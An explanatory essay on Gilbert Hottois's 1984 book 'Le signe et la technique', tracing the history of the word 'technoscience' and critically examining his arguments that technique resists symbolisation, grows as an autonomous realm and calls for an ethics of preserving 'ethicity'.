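# Gilbert Hottois's "Le signe et la technique" (1984) and the spread of the word "technoscience"

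## What is the book, and where did the word "technoscience" come from?

*Le signe et la technique* ("The Sign and Technique") is a work of philosophy about modern technology and why philosophers have trouble thinking about it. Its author, Gilbert Hottois (1946–2019), was a Belgian philosopher at the Université Libre de Bruxelles. The French *la technique* is broader than the English "technique", and Hottois used it to mean modern tools, methods and industrial systems taken together as one phenomenon. "Sign" stands for language, meaning and value, through which, on the traditional view, human beings relate to the world. Hottois held that sign and technique differ in kind, so philosophy, which works with signs, has no ready place for technique. He is also known for the word "technoscience", his name for contemporary science seen as an activity that operates on and transforms things and is inseparable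 from technique. The book is his main statement of the thinking behind that word, although he mostly avoided the word while writing it.

The Paris publisher Aubier published *Le signe et la technique* in 1984 with the subtitle *La philosophie à l'épreuve de la technique*, "philosophy put to the test by technique". The book had 222 pages, including a 14-page bibliography, and opened with a preface by Jacques Ellul, the French theorist of technological society. Vrin, another Paris publisher, reissued it in 2018 with an afterword that Hottois wrote in 2017.

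The Vrin edition has forty short chapters in four sections. The first, "A l'enseigne du signe" ("Under the Sign of the Sign"), sets out the traditional picture of the human being as a creature of language and value, and of science as contemplating and saying what is. The French philosopher Jean-Yves Goffi points out in *Gilbert Hottois, penseur de la technique* (1988) that Hottois insisted he was reporting other people's views in this section. The second, "La technique inassignable" (roughly "Technique Without a Place"), challenges that picture. The third, "Le règne technique", plays on *règne*, which means both "reign" and "kingdom" in the biological sense, and treats technique as a realm with its own kind of growth. The fourth, "Entre signe et technique", discusses what ethics and politics remain possible.

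### A philosophy confined to language

Hottois came to technology from the philosophy of language. In 1976 he published a book on Wittgenstein and submitted a doctoral thesis in Brussels on the "inflation of language" in contemporary philosophy. A shortened version of the thesis appeared in 1979 as *L'inflation du langage dans la philosophie contemporaine*, and in 1981 he published another book on language, *Pour une métaphilosophie du langage*. In a lecture to the philosophical society of Quebec in October 1985, he presented the books of 1979, 1981 and 1984 as three treatments of a single problem. The printed lecture, *L'inflation du langage et la dissociation du sens dans la philosophie contemporaine* (Hottois, 1986), is his most compact account of that problem.

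The book starts from Hottois's view that the most distinctive feature of twentieth-century philosophy was its interest in language, more so than its interest in history or politics, which earlier centuries had shared. English-speaking philosophers had openly turned their subject into the philosophy of language. The French and the Germans resisted for longer but then, from the 1950s and 1960s, went further, with hermeneutics (the theory of interpretation), structuralism and philosophy conceived as writing.

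To explain what had gone wrong with language, Hottois first described healthy language, which he said has two poles. One is reference, the tie between words and things. Taken to its extreme, it leads to the ideal of a language with exactly one name for each thing, in which Venus would be called "Venus" and never "the morning star" or "the evening star". The other pole, which he called *signifiance*, is what language itself adds to our grasp of things, including the angle, the colour, and the freedom to keep answering words with more words. Healthy language combines both. Hottois compared it to a creeper, because it connects people to the world flexibly, without pinning them to it. He thought classical philosophy kept the two poles in balance because it tried to state the meaning of what exists.

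Hottois calls the loss of that balance secondarity, the condition of a philosophy that speaks about language and no longer directly about things. He took the term from the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov, who had used it for certain powers peculiar to human speech. We can use words to talk about words; produce sentences that neither denote nor represent anything, such as lies and repetitions; and use a word in a new sense and still be understood. Todorov was describing a normal and constitutive trait of language. Hottois accepted the description but used it as a diagnosis, because he thought contemporary philosophers were exercising these powers and very little else.

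He distinguished two forms. In metalinguistic secondarity, one language takes another as its object. Goffi names Bertrand Russell and A. J. Ayer as representatives, and gives the example of a physicist who says that heat causes a metal bar to expand. The philosopher asks what the physicist means by "cause" rather than looking for the true cause of the expansion. A philosopher of Russell's persuasion may well answer that the physicist means nothing very precise and would do better to speak of "initial conditions". The philosopher is no longer talking about metal bars, but the physicist still is, so philosophy stays indirectly connected to the world through the physicist's language.

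The second form has no such proxy. Hottois coined the adjective "adlinguistic" for language that spreads sideways without end, in the margins of other texts and in reply to them. He had in mind hermeneutics from Heidegger to Hans-Georg Gadamer, and also Jacques Derrida. He complained that Gadamer, in his hermeneutics, repeats that we are bound to interpret reality instead of interpreting it. He added that describing the essence of dialogue is not the same as holding one. In his 1979 book he had collected doctrines of this kind, such as that being is language, that everything is dialogue, and that writing is older than the experience of what is present (the last is recognisably Derrida's), and wondered how eminent thinkers could have arrived at them. Goffi illustrates their strangeness with Molière's Monsieur Jourdain, who is amazed to learn that he speaks prose when he asks for his nightcap,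 and would be more amazed to learn that the nightcap, too, is always already language.

In the Quebec lecture, Hottois hypothesized that philosophers retreated to language because it was all that remained to them. Modern science, he suggested, had used calculation and experiment to take over the task of dealing with what lies outside language, and technique had begun to alter the speaking animal itself.

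Here he brought in the comparison with schizophrenia, which rests on foreclosure, the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's term for a failure more radical than repression. The patient never takes a painful thing into the order of symbols at all, rather than pushing it out of mind. As Goffi reports the argument, from a 1983 essay whose analysis recurs in *Le signe et la technique*, foreclosure combines an inability to symbolise some part of reality with confinement among symbols and an extraordinary multiplication of them. Hottois found the same combination in philosophy. He argued that philosophers cannot symbolise technique, and that their endless commentary on commentary is the accompanying profusion of signs. He hedged the claim, calling it legitimate "at least as a highly significant metaphor".

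The hedge is wise because the comparison suits the adlinguistic writers far better than it suits Russell or Ayer, who never lost confidence that science describes a world beyond words. Hottois partly conceded this when he told his audience in Quebec that the confinement was worse in French and German philosophy than in English. Even if philosophers did talk about language too much, something other than technology may have led them to it, such as the new logic of Frege and Russell. Hottois inferred a common cause from this shared preoccupation with language, and the strength of that inference depends on how well rival causes can be ruled out.

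Still, the diagnosis that philosophy has shut out technique explains why Hottois, a philosopher of language, wrote a book that looks at technique directly, and why he wanted a new word.

### Who coined "technoscience"?

Hottois told the story of the word several times, most fully in English in *Technoscience* (Hottois 2018), a chapter of *French Philosophy of Technology*. He wrote most of the chapter in 2006 and later added an epilogue on first uses. He says the word, at first hyphenated, appears throughout his 1976 thesis. He quotes the first sentence in which he used it, which presents the thesis's hypothesis: "what is barred from contemporary philosophy is techno-science". Later in the sentence, he refers to a cosmic confrontation and a cosmos "with trans-human possibilities".

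In this sentence Hottois was thinking about what might become of the human species over cosmic stretches of time, not about laboratories or funding, although "technoscience" now sounds like a term from research policy. He was also using the words "post-human" and "ab-human" in those years. He later said that science fiction had given the idea its imaginative form, and that its writers had in some ways understood contemporary science more deeply than philosophers of science had. His *Généalogies philosophique, politique et imaginaire de la technoscience* (2014) discusses at length Bruce Sterling's novel *Schismatrix* and the "Culture", the far-future civilisation of Iain M. Banks. Those works came after 1976 and cannot have shaped the coinage, but his discussion of them shows that he thought the idea belonged with science fiction. He had also written a science-fiction novel in 1981, *Species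 Technica*, which stayed unpublished for twenty years.

The word first appeared in a title in 1978, in Hottois's short article "Éthique et techno-science", published in *La pensée et les hommes*, a Belgian journal of philosophy and secular ethics. Hottois later remarked that the title implies that a science that acts on things must raise practical questions, but admitted that he had hardly dealt with them at the time. He used the word more polemically, to criticize philosophers who stayed at the level of language, philosophers of science who saw only theories and statements, and philosophies of history, including Marxist ones, that left out cosmic and biological time.

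Hottois very probably coined "technoscience" in French, since neither he nor the later historians of the term cited here report an earlier French use. In English the word is a generation older, though Hottois himself traced it back only to 1970, in a few American books on the environment, urban planning and science policy. He allowed that one of these writers might have used it slightly earlier. The most developed American use he found was in W. Henry Lambright's *Governing Science and Technology* (1976), published the year of Hottois's thesis. Lambright, a political scientist at Syracuse University, called bodies such as NASA and the National Institutes of Health "technoscience agencies". Hottois concluded that the word had arisen independently in America and in French during the 1970s.

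That dating is too late. In the same collection, *Toward a Philosophy of Technosciences* (Bensaude Vincent and Loeve, 2018) draws on research by the French philosopher Dominique Raynaud, who traced "technoscience" to the years just after the Second World War. The political scientist Harold Lasswell used it in 1946, in a *Yale Law Journal* article on world organisation, and again in 1948 and 1957. In the 1960s it appeared in writing on national defence, on pesticides and, in *Audubon Magazine*, on birds of prey. Lynton Caldwell and William Deville wrote of "technoscientific societies" in a 1968 course syllabus on science and public policy. Hottois himself found "techno-science" in the 1959 English version of a speech that Edgar Schieldrop gave to Danish engineers in 1956 in honour of the physicist Niels Bohr.

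Hottois was not the first to use the word, as Bensaude Vincent and Loeve acknowledge, but his claim to have coined it independently remains plausible. A Belgian student of Wittgenstein had little reason to read American law reviews or a magazine about birds, and the American word meant something different. Lambright applied it to government agencies that fund both science and technology, a usage that still treats research and application as separate activities. Hottois denied that they were separate. Bensaude Vincent and Loeve credit him with being the first to give the term real philosophical weight, which seems right, although they also write that he coined it for a philosophical programme "in the 1980s", a date that his texts of 1976 and 1978 rule out.

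The word is most often misattributed to Gaston Bachelard (1884–1962), the French philosopher of science. A 2003 anthology of the philosophy of technology, edited by Robert Scharff and Val Dusek, names him as the originator and suggests that Bruno Latour, the French sociologist of science, borrowed the term from him. The mistake is understandable, because Bachelard stressed in *Le nouvel esprit scientifique* (1934) how far mathematical and technical operations governed the new physics, and he called contemporary science *science technique*, "technical science". That phrase comes close to Hottois's idea, but it is a noun with an adjective, not the compound "technoscience". Hottois did see a real kinship between Bachelard's thinking and his own. Quantum mechanics, which inspired Bachelard, succeeds as a set of operations but resists attempts to read it as a picture of reality, and Hottois saw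 the same character in technoscience. He thought Werner Heisenberg and Heidegger were also groping for the idea without having the word.

According to Guchet's *Les technosciences* (2011), Gilbert Simondon, the French philosopher of technical objects, used only the adjective "technoscientific", in one late article, and had probably read Hottois by then. Jean-Pierre Séris, in *La technique* (1994), named Hottois as the inventor of the word on one page and Ellul on another.

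### The word in the book of 1984

Hottois had been using the word "technoscience" for eight years when *Le signe et la technique* came out, so it did not originate there. The book also relies little on the word, which appears in only one of its forty chapter titles, "Science, technique et techno-science", at the head of the second section. In his history of the term, Hottois explained that he grew hesitant about it during the 1980s and often wrote "technique" instead, while continuing to think "technoscience". Philosophers and scientists responded to the newer word with incomprehension, irony or anger. The reaction was fiercest in France, where people had made it a symbol for everything they disliked about the age, from technocracy and multinational capitalism to pollution and American power.

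This is a recollection from some twenty years later, and the writings of the time show a less consistent retreat from the word. The other book that Hottois published in 1984, *Pour une éthique dans un univers technicien*, openly uses "techno-science" in a passage that Goffi quotes. A year later, in the Quebec lecture, Hottois said he preferred the name "techno-science" for modern and contemporary science because it marks how deeply technical operation has entered into science. In that lecture, "techno-science" names a kind of science, while "technique" names the whole order of operation and manipulation that he set against the sign, including drugs that act on the brain and the computers to which societies were beginning to transfer their records. Because *Le signe et la technique* is about that whole order, Hottois had reason to use the older and wider word in its title, apart from the hostility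 that the newer one attracted.

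## Why does Hottois think technique cannot be put into words and symbols?

No one doubts that people can talk about technique. Engineers write manuals, and Hottois himself wrote a book. What he denied is that people can give technique a place in the order of meanings and values. The title of the book's second section calls technique *inassignable*, and the argument for that adjective runs through the first two sections. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

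1. Traditional philosophy defines the human being as the living thing that speaks. By speaking, people turn the cosmos into a world and time into history.
2. Technique then gets its place as humanity's instrument in that history. Marxism is the book's model case.
3. Modern technique, however, acts on things through causes and not through meaning.
4. It can act in the same way on human beings and alter them, so humanity cannot be the fixed measure of technique.
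5. Anthropologism, the view that technique is a means by which humanity fulfils its own nature, therefore fails.

### The place that tradition offers

Hottois's argument starts from the claim that humans make their world through language. Vacca (2008), in *L'accompagnamento filosofico alle tecnoscienze*, a thesis written at Padua, follows the book's account closely. The senses first encounter nature as a confusing excess of things. A community makes a world of these things by naming them, ranking them and holding them at a distance, and it makes a history out of mere succession by telling what happened. Values matter as much as names, because if no sign counted for more than another, no thing or act would either. On this view, language is not a tool that people invented at some point, because conceiving of a tool requires distinguishing an end from a means, and that takes words and values.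 Since words come before tools, technique starts out subordinate to language.

History also has a direction. In myth, time is circular. Judaism and Christianity made it a line leading to a fulfilment, and from the eighteenth century secular thinkers kept the line but replaced salvation with the gradual completion of human nature. Technique removes the obstacles to that completion. In Marxism, as Goffi reports Hottois's reading, the human essence becomes real in and through history, and technique drives that history or is at least its main aid. When history ends, humanity passes from necessity to freedom, and the essence of the species is realised in each person.

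Marxism is a well-chosen opponent because it gives technique the leading role in human history, which makes it harder to refute than the view that technique is just a box of tools. On Hottois's reading, Marxism still treats technique as a means for humanity to fulfil itself. He saw the same pattern in otherwise different outlooks, such as the belief in progress, utilitarianism, hopes of direct democracy through a worldwide computer network, and dreams of the superman, from eugenics to the cyborg.

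Hottois accepted this picture of older techniques. Goffi gives the example of the Nambikwara, the Brazilian people whom Claude Lévi-Strauss described in *Tristes tropiques*, whose means of survival fit within their culture. In the Quebec lecture of 1985, Hottois said that culture used to contain technique in this way, as a set of tools that extended the natural organs. He thought this relation was now reversing, because technique had come to surround nature and was beginning to contain culture as well, as societies copied their symbols into connected computers.

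### Speech against chemistry

According to the lecture, a symbol leaves the world as it is, whereas technique physically replaces one order with another. Naming a forest may make it sacred or turn it into a border, but it doesn't cut down any trees. The difference is clearest when symbols and technique are applied to a human being, and here Hottois turned to psychoanalysis.

Hottois contrasted psychoanalysis with chemical, electrical and surgical interventions in the brain. The psychoanalyst's patient, as he put it, suffers from language. The analyst listens and gets the patient to speak, without giving medicine. This undoes painful symbols and corrects distorted speech, so the trouble, the treatment and the cure all belong to the order of signs. Electrical stimulation of chosen brain areas, he said, can heighten or dull pain, pleasure, aggression and docility, and experimenters had changed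 what animals learned without going through their senses. Research on neurotransmitters, the molecules that regulate signals between nerve cells, was showing how far mood, memory and even the intensity of symbolic activity depend on brain chemistry.

The contrast is therefore Hottois's own, but Goffi worked out the chemical side using phencyclidine, or PCP, an anaesthetic that became a street drug. In a French medical journal of 1984, Goffi found doctors who could not tell the state it induces from schizophrenia with an acute onset. Both seemed to involve a disturbance of the neurotransmitter dopamine, so the doctors hoped that PCP would soon help them understand the biochemistry of the illness. A treatment based on that knowledge would regulate dopamine regardless of what the patient's delusions meant, and nobody would need to speak. Goffi remarks that the neurotic at least has a destiny,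 whereas the regulation of dopamine is only biochemistry.

The example needs correcting, because PCP causes psychosis rather than treating it, and pharmacologists now trace its effects mainly to another neurotransmitter, glutamate. Dopamine-blocking drugs, which doctors have used against schizophrenia since the 1950s, would illustrate the point better. Goffi also calls the technical intervention much more effective than the symbolic one, but he is comparing the psychoanalysis of neurotics with the chemistry of a psychosis, a different kind of illness. The contrast between symbolic and technical treatment still holds, because it concerns how each treatment works, not how effective it is.

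The argument that technique acts through causes proves less than Hottois wanted, though. Earthquakes and plagues also act through causes, and people have always found meaning in them. If acting causally put a thing beyond the reach of symbols, nature would be beyond their reach too, yet language is supposed to turn nature into a world. Vacca reports that Hottois treats technique differently from nature because language is a natural way of relating to a natural environment. Most technical objects, by contrast, are "black boxes" to the people who live among them, so any symbolic grasp of them is fanciful or metaphorical. But the people who made thunder a god didn't understand how it worked either.

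Simondon drew a different conclusion from the same difficulty. In *La technoscience*, a lecture from around 2000, Hottois reports Simondon's view that technique is foreign only to an outdated culture, which still pictures it as a gigantic toolbox, and that education could fix this. To answer Simondon, Hottois needs a reason why no culture, however well informed, could assimilate technique. His best reason is that technique can change the beings who would have to assimilate it.

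### A measure that changes

In *Pour une éthique dans un univers technicien*, his other book of 1984, Hottois wrote that if man is to supply the measure of techno-science, the thing he measures must not affect him. A metal ruler that expands in the heat is a poor instrument for finding out how much other things expand. *Le signe et la technique* lists the ways in which technique was getting a hold on the human ruler, and Goffi reproduces the headings:

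- essential manipulations of the life cycle, from conception to death;
- changes to the pathways of learning;
- manipulation of external experience;
- manipulation of internal experience;
- the complex reconstruction of the human being, meaning the cyborg;
- "specific" manipulations, apparently in the sense of manipulations of the species.

Goffi's examples include sperm banks, test-tube babies, sensory prostheses and genetic manipulation, which already existed, and cloning and the control of ageing, which he thought possible. He adds the idea of implanting small artificial memories, which would bear on personal identity. In his most striking example, a biochemical treatment stops ageing for good. Most of philosophy from Plato's *Phaedo* to Heidegger's *Being and Time*, he writes, would then be as impenetrable to the people treated as mineral formations are to a layman, because they would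 no longer share the experience of mortality those works discuss. He overstates the point, since people who did not age could still die in accidents, but they would certainly read the *Phaedo* differently.

The argument relies little on the techniques that already existed, because a child conceived in a laboratory dish, for example, grows up to be an ordinary human being. It depends on the more drastic techniques, which need only be possible. Anthropologism is the view that technique serves a human nature given in advance, and this cannot be the whole truth if technique could replace that nature with another.

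A Marxist might reply that Marx never took human nature to be fixed, since he held that people change their own nature by working on the world. Hottois's distinction between metamorphosis and mutation addresses this reply. In a sentence that Vacca quotes, he compares history to a chrysalis and says that on the traditional view man awaits metamorphosis and not mutation. A caterpillar changes a great deal, but only into what it already had the potential to become, whereas a mutation has no predetermined result. For the reply to work, the Marxist would have to give up the idea of an essence awaiting fulfilment, which is why technique was regarded as an instrument in the first place.

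The word "measure" is harder to defend. People can judge a proposed change by the values they hold now, just as someone may refuse a drug for fear of what it would make them want. If human beings can be altered, there is no guarantee that their successors will share those values. That is enough to refute anthropologism, with its promise of fulfilment for one and the same humanity, but people still have some basis for judging where technique is taking them.

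### Heidegger as ally and as symptom

Heidegger had already attacked the idea that technique is a human means. In "The Question Concerning Technology", published in a 1954 collection, he called the common conception of technique "instrumental and anthropological". Goffi takes him to have meant the everyday idea that a technique is a means to some end, as a car is a means of transport. Hottois goes further and makes the same criticism of the most enlightened modern thinking, in which technique is supposed to serve a much grander purpose, uniting humanity with its essence.

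In *La technoscience*, Hottois recounts Heidegger's history of technique, which starts from the Greek *technè*, a know-how that helped things to unfold when they could not do so unaided. According to Heidegger, this turned over twenty-five centuries into a project of total mastery that treats both nature and human beings as a stock of materials and energy. Technique therefore only appears to serve people, because they too are used.

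Hottois disagrees with Heidegger about the remedy. Heidegger sought it in a new way of thinking and speaking that would listen to traditional language, since he held that language is the being of man and the house of Being. He thought the worst danger was that technology would take over language itself, through artificial and computer languages. Hottois classes this position as technophobia because it lets people come to terms with their condition only through symbols, never by remaking it.

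In the Quebec lecture, Hottois treats the same attachment to language as a symptom of secondarity, philosophy's retreat into talk about language. He argues that Heidegger set out to say what being means but ended up repeating that being and language belong together.

Both parts of the reading are in Hottois's own texts, though he is not always careful with the evidence. At the end of the lecture, he credits Heidegger with finally granting technique a "metaphysical weight" in an interview published just after Heidegger's death. Hottois says that Heidegger asked there what now takes the place of ontology and answered "cybernetics". In the version that Goffi cites, the question comes from the magazine *Der Spiegel* and is about philosophy, not ontology. Hottois also presents this answer as the point where Heidegger stopped seeing technique as a harmless set of instruments, which is odd because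 Heidegger had already rejected that view in his 1954 essay.

Hottois may have been closer to Heidegger than he liked. In *Gilbert Hottois, Entre symboles & technosciences*, a review of Hottois's collected essays, Damar Singh (1997) finds something Heideggerian in Hottois's insistence that philosophy keep asking about being, especially human being. The capitalised essences of the 1984 book fit that description. In his 2017 afterword, Hottois wrote that one of his differences with the book was that he had abandoned its "essentialist and literary" style.

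### Is science on the side of technique?

Hottois also argued that science itself, and not only its applications, is operative, meaning that it acts on things directly and does not interpret or represent them. He was rejecting a conception of science he called logotheoretical, which makes science a matter of discourse and contemplation. On that view, physicists describe the world and engineers use their descriptions, so technique could still be put into words through theory. As Guchet explains in *Les technosciences*, Hottois found this conception in nearly all twentieth-century philosophy of science, from the Vienna Circle through Popper to Kuhn and Feyerabend. Hottois (2004), in *Philosophy of Science, Philosophy of Technology*, attributed this to the discipline's origins in the philosophy of language.

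According to the Quebec lecture, ancient science asked what things are and prized seeing and defining. Modern science replaced this with experiment and calculation, and Hottois counts both as operations. Calculation is the less obvious case, since mathematics is full of signs. But for Hottois a sign in the full sense carries meaning and lets us see something, and he denied that mathematical symbols do either. He appealed to Leibniz, who had called calculating thought "blind". A person solving an equation moves symbols by rule and need not picture anything until the answer comes out. Hottois used this argument against the defenders of pure research. In a 1983 essay that Goffi quotes, and again in *Le signe et la technique*, he argued that such research is pure only in the sense that it is mathematical, and that mathematics manipulates signs in order to manipulate things.

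Hottois also drew support from physics. When physicists speak of waves and particles, they are using metaphors. According to Vacca, Hottois thought these metaphors create the things they seem to describe, whereas an ordinary metaphor starts from something that already exists. The physicists' metaphors also create the illusion that words give access to a realm that people reach only through instruments and calculation. In his chapter of *French Philosophy of Technology*, edited by Loeve, Guchet and Bensaude Vincent (2018), Hottois similarly cites a 1955 lecture in which Heisenberg held that theory no longer concerns reality itself but the scientist's interactions with it.

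Bachelard saw that instruments help to produce the phenomena that scientists study, but he regarded an instrument as materialised theory. A thermometer, for instance, embodies a law about the expansion of liquids, so the theory comes before the instrument. *Les technosciences* describes Hottois as wanting to give up this priority of theory more frankly than Bachelard had, and to include everything non-linguistic about science, not just its instruments. By Vacca's account, Hottois reversed the order, treating theory as one more instrument and the real as whatever people can reproduce, manipulate and transform.

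### Goffi's objection

Goffi admired the book but thought its argument was open to attack at this point. He recognised in it instrumentalism, the doctrine that a physical theory is a mathematical device for predicting experimental results and does not describe or explain anything. Realists such as Mario Bunge and Karl Popper reject this because they hold that theories refer to things in the world. A theory can also explain much more than it predicts. The standard example is Darwin's theory of evolution, which explains a great deal about living species but is little help in predicting which ones will come next. Goffi added that if theories were only formalism, popular science would be impossible, because they would contain nothing to popularise. He concluded that if theory lies outside the operative, even if only in principle, then strictly speaking there is no techno-science.

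A defender of Hottois can answer the point about popular science in the case of quantum physics, because popular books on the subject describe waves and particles, metaphors that Hottois had already discounted. The answer fails for evolution, because Darwin wrote *On the Origin of Species* without equations and stated the theory itself in plain words. Evolution is an especially awkward case for Hottois. Vacca reports that he considered an evolutionary perspective indispensable for destroying the illusion that everything centres on humanity, and a theory that only made predictions could not do that.

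The claim about mathematics has a further weakness, which Goffi does not mention. Blind calculation is only one stage of a physicist's work. Somebody has to decide beforehand that one letter stands for mass and another for force, and afterwards read the result as a statement about a body. Without these steps, the calculation could not guide the manipulation of anything.

The better defence relies on experiment and drops the claim that theories lack content. Hottois's encyclopedia entry *Technoscience* describes a line of transgenic mice that researchers have used since the 1980s to study how certain cancers arise. Such a mouse is both a living animal and a patented invention, and nobody could study it until somebody had made it. Knowing and making are entangled here even if genetics describes the mouse truly. Realists can welcome this, as Ian Hacking argued in *Representing and Intervening*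 (1983) that the ability to use electrons as tools is the best reason to believe they exist.

Hottois later moved some way in this direction. In his chapter for Loeve and colleagues, he recommends materialism purely as a method for acting and transforming, which leaves open what matter ultimately is. He also grants that research would soon collapse if scientists let interests from outside science override values such as objectivity and truth. The drawback of this defence is that "technoscience" then describes the way much present-day research works, and no longer what science essentially is.

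The fourth step, that technique can alter human beings, does not depend on the claim about mathematics. It requires only that drugs, surgery and genetic techniques causally change people. A realist, who believes that dopamine exists, will find that easier to accept than an instrumentalist will. Goffi rejects the operative view of theory but still calls anthropologism superficial.

A scientific description of how dopamine works weakens the thesis that technique lies wholly beyond words, because it gives people a true account, in language, of a technique that may change them. They may still lack an account of what the change is for, and that was always the more plausible part of Hottois's case. He later softened the rest. In *La technoscience* he faults Simondon for overlooking that language is itself subtly material and technical, something invented and artificial. That is hard to reconcile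 with the early chapter of *Le signe et la technique* called "L'homme n'est pas techno-logue", which puts language before every tool.

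## Where does the book say technique is heading, and what should people do?

If technique is not humanity's instrument, something other than human purposes must explain how it develops, and the third section of *Le signe et la technique* turns to biology for that explanation. The section describes technique as a realm of its own, like the animal kingdom, that develops the way species evolve, through unplanned variations. The fourth section asks what people can still do about it.

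### A realm without a plan

According to Vacca, Hottois traced the usual idea of technical progress to two mistakes. People think of technique as a mere means, and they imagine its growth as the work of one great inventor who carries out an idea as an artist would. An inventor may have an aim, but Hottois thought technique as a whole grows without one. He called this growth "a combinatory proliferation" in every direction, in which existing techniques combine into new ones and people supply the purpose afterwards.

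The technical realm still needs human beings to build and maintain it, but Hottois denied that this puts them in charge. The biological comparison supports his view, since plants do not govern the animals that depend on them.

Hottois placed technique last in a sequence of three: biological evolution, history and "techno-evolution". History is the episode in which one species changed through language and culture. He expected the changes after it to be mutations, like those before it.

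This growth produces the technocosm, a world rebuilt by technique that replaces nature as the human environment. Vacca reports that Hottois compared it to a city whose roads, telecommunications and media close in on the inhabitants. People are born, live and die in the technocosm, as they once did in nature. They also come to see what is left of nature in technical terms, with a leaf as a machine and a forest as a system for producing energy. Space travel is the extreme case, because it keeps people alive where there is no natural environment.

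One chapter, "La clôture informatique du système", argues that computers close the system. Ideologies such as the belief in progress only seem to fit technique into human language, whereas computerisation, on Vacca's account, really does fit language into technique. Once encoded, a sign sets off a physical operation and no longer means or shows anything. Hottois concluded that people were losing the last place outside technique from which they could judge it.

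This is a fair description of what happens inside a computer, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A letter stored on a disk still means the same thing to whoever reads it. Hottois must also assume that people will hand over their thinking and deciding, and Vacca reports that Hottois did expect this as the final stage.

### "Everything is possible"

Hottois gave the technical realm one rule, "everything is possible", and used it to cover three claims. The first is that matter, living things and human beings are malleable, and nothing in their nature fixes in advance what technique can make of them. The second is a prediction that whatever is possible will be done. The third is an imperative, that one *must* do whatever can be done. Hottois called this imperative "an-ethical" because every ethics rules out some acts and the imperative rules out none. Goffi points out that Hannah Arendt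 had identified the same slogan as the basic belief of totalitarianism.

None of these claims implies the next. People might be able to remake themselves and decline to do so, and even if they were certain to do it, that would not make it a duty. Vacca reports that in *Le paradigme bioéthique* (1990) Hottois himself later distinguished a policy of trying everything possible from two claims, that everything is possible and that people must do all they can. The policy only rules out setting limits before the experiment.

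The prediction is the weakest of the three. In Goffi's version, the drastic interventions on human beings will happen if they are possible, and if they are not, still more radical ones are possible and will happen instead. Nothing could count against this, since it sets no date and replaces every failed example with another. The book also describes a future in which the prediction would be false. Vacca reports Hottois's warning that a short burst of techno-evolution might halt cultural evolution without replacing it. The motives that drive technical work would then disappear, and humanity would become a dead branch of evolution, with many possibilities forever untried.

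### A million years on

Hottois liked to ask what will become of man in a million years, and thought nobody could answer. Goffi compares the question to asking, at the end of the Pliocene, more than two million years ago, what the upright walkers of the steppe would evolve into.

Hottois's argument for the comparison, as Missa (2021) sets it out in *Gilbert Hottois y "Species Technica"*, is that people can barely foresee the inventions that will come out of present science, and have no chance of foreseeing those that depend on layers of knowledge nobody has yet. Karl Popper had similarly argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that no one can predict the course of history, because it depends on the growth of knowledge. Hottois added that prediction is also difficult because the people concerned may change. He asked in the book how a community would think and act if its members had keener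 senses and a hundred times the intellectual power.

Hottois therefore dismissed the American futurist Alvin Toffler's idea, in *Future Shock*, that humanity could take charge of its own evolution. He objected that people could steer evolution only if they knew beforehand what each experiment would do to them, and then it would no longer be an experiment.

Hottois called this condition "black transcendence" and defined it as "the blind and mute engendering of the future". It is a transcendence because signs cannot capture it, and it is black because it has no meaning. In his thesis he had called the same experience the "cosmic wall". Vacca explains that religions and philosophies have always had names for what escapes language, such as God or Being, and that "the future" plays this role in the technical realm. Hottois thought the blind process was older than technique, since it also produced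 the human species. If it were called God, it would be a dark god, but he warned equally against making it a devil, because a devil has intentions and is much easier to understand than a process that has none.

The argument about research is sound for very long periods but weaker over ten or twenty years, because much of the relevant knowledge already exists. Most decisions about technology concern periods no longer than that.

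### What Hottois took from Ellul

Much of this account comes from Jacques Ellul. Goffi traces the idea that technique develops causally, without a goal, to Ellul's *Le système technicien* (1977), and Vacca finds in the same book the model for treating technique as a system that includes computerisation. In his lecture *La technoscience*, Hottois summarised Ellul's idea of the autonomy of technique: whatever is technically possible will be done, human beings merely carry out that imperative, and the belief that technique serves them is a myth. All three points also appear in the 1984 book.

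Hottois disagreed with Ellul about what lies behind technique and what could save people from it. Ellul set technique against culture and, according to Hottois, saw only one way out, a return to the civilisation of symbol and word, by which Ellul meant Christian culture. In *Le signe et la technique*, Hottois treats technique as a continuation of the evolution that produced human beings. In his view, there is no stable natural order behind technique to return to, and tradition has no special authority over what comes next.

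### Keeping ethics possible

One response would be to give in and let technique change the species in any way at all. Goffi calls this attitude "futurist" and says that Hottois rejected it. Goffi also objects that handing humanity over to technique as its destiny still assigns humanity a destiny, which is the anthropologism that Hottois set out to refute.

Hottois was also unwilling to keep human beings exactly as they are. According to Vacca, he thought the logic of the anti-technical reaction leads to giving up technique altogether. In his companion book, *Pour une éthique dans un univers technicien* (1984), he recommended a middle way of trying some possibilities and refusing others, which requires a criterion for choosing. The obvious one, the good of man, seemed to him too vague, and it brings back the idea that technique serves humanity.

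He proposed instead to preserve ethicity, the capacity to be moved by ethical questions, which comes before any particular morality. His best reason is that its loss could not be undone. People who still care about right and wrong can later reject an ideology, even one that has done terrible harm, but if a mutation removed that caring, nobody would be left who wanted it back. Because all moralities depend on ethicity, Hottois could defend it without founding a morality of his own.

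Hottois offered no proof that ethicity is worth preserving. He wrote that the motive for preserving it is love, the only "unsuspected source of resistance" to the technical imperative. He also warned against the temptation to turn love into a theology, which he called "white transcendence". He thought Christianity was especially conducive to it. Love gives rise to prudence, which he called "cosmic" because it has to operate without any guarantee from God or nature.

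Prudence requires people who can exercise it, and on this point Hottois qualified his claim that technique is autonomous. As long as technique needs human technicians to grow, what people say and value can still influence it. He gave politicians a special role because they handle both signs and technical power. He saw a danger in government by technocrats with no sense of culture or history.

Research on human embryos that does not benefit the embryo itself shows how the criterion might work. Vacca reports that when Hottois discussed such research in 1990, he rejected both the view that an embryo is always a person and the view that it is little more than biological material, and wanted judgment case by case. The 1984 criterion would forbid using the research to produce children who could not feel concern for others. It would not forbid a study of why early embryos fail to develop, because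 the study leaves everyone's moral capacities as they were. The criterion does not settle the many questions in between, such as how long researchers may keep an embryo alive or whether they may create one for research, because these are disputes between particular moralities and Hottois designed it to avoid taking sides in them.

It is also unclear what ethicity includes. Goffi equates preserving it with maintaining an authentically human life on earth, which is very close to the philosopher Hans Jonas's 1979 imperative, but he admits that such a life is hard to define. He suggests that Hottois may have meant being able to live through what Karl Jaspers called limit situations, such as death, suffering and guilt. A treatment that stopped ageing would then be suspect, because it would weaken the experience of mortality, whereas it would be harmless if ethicity only means being able to care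 about others and to choose. The reading based on limit situations also comes close to protecting suffering for its own sake. Hottois had seen this problem in his 1979 book, where he asked whether one could choose to keep natural man without giving suffering an inalienable value.

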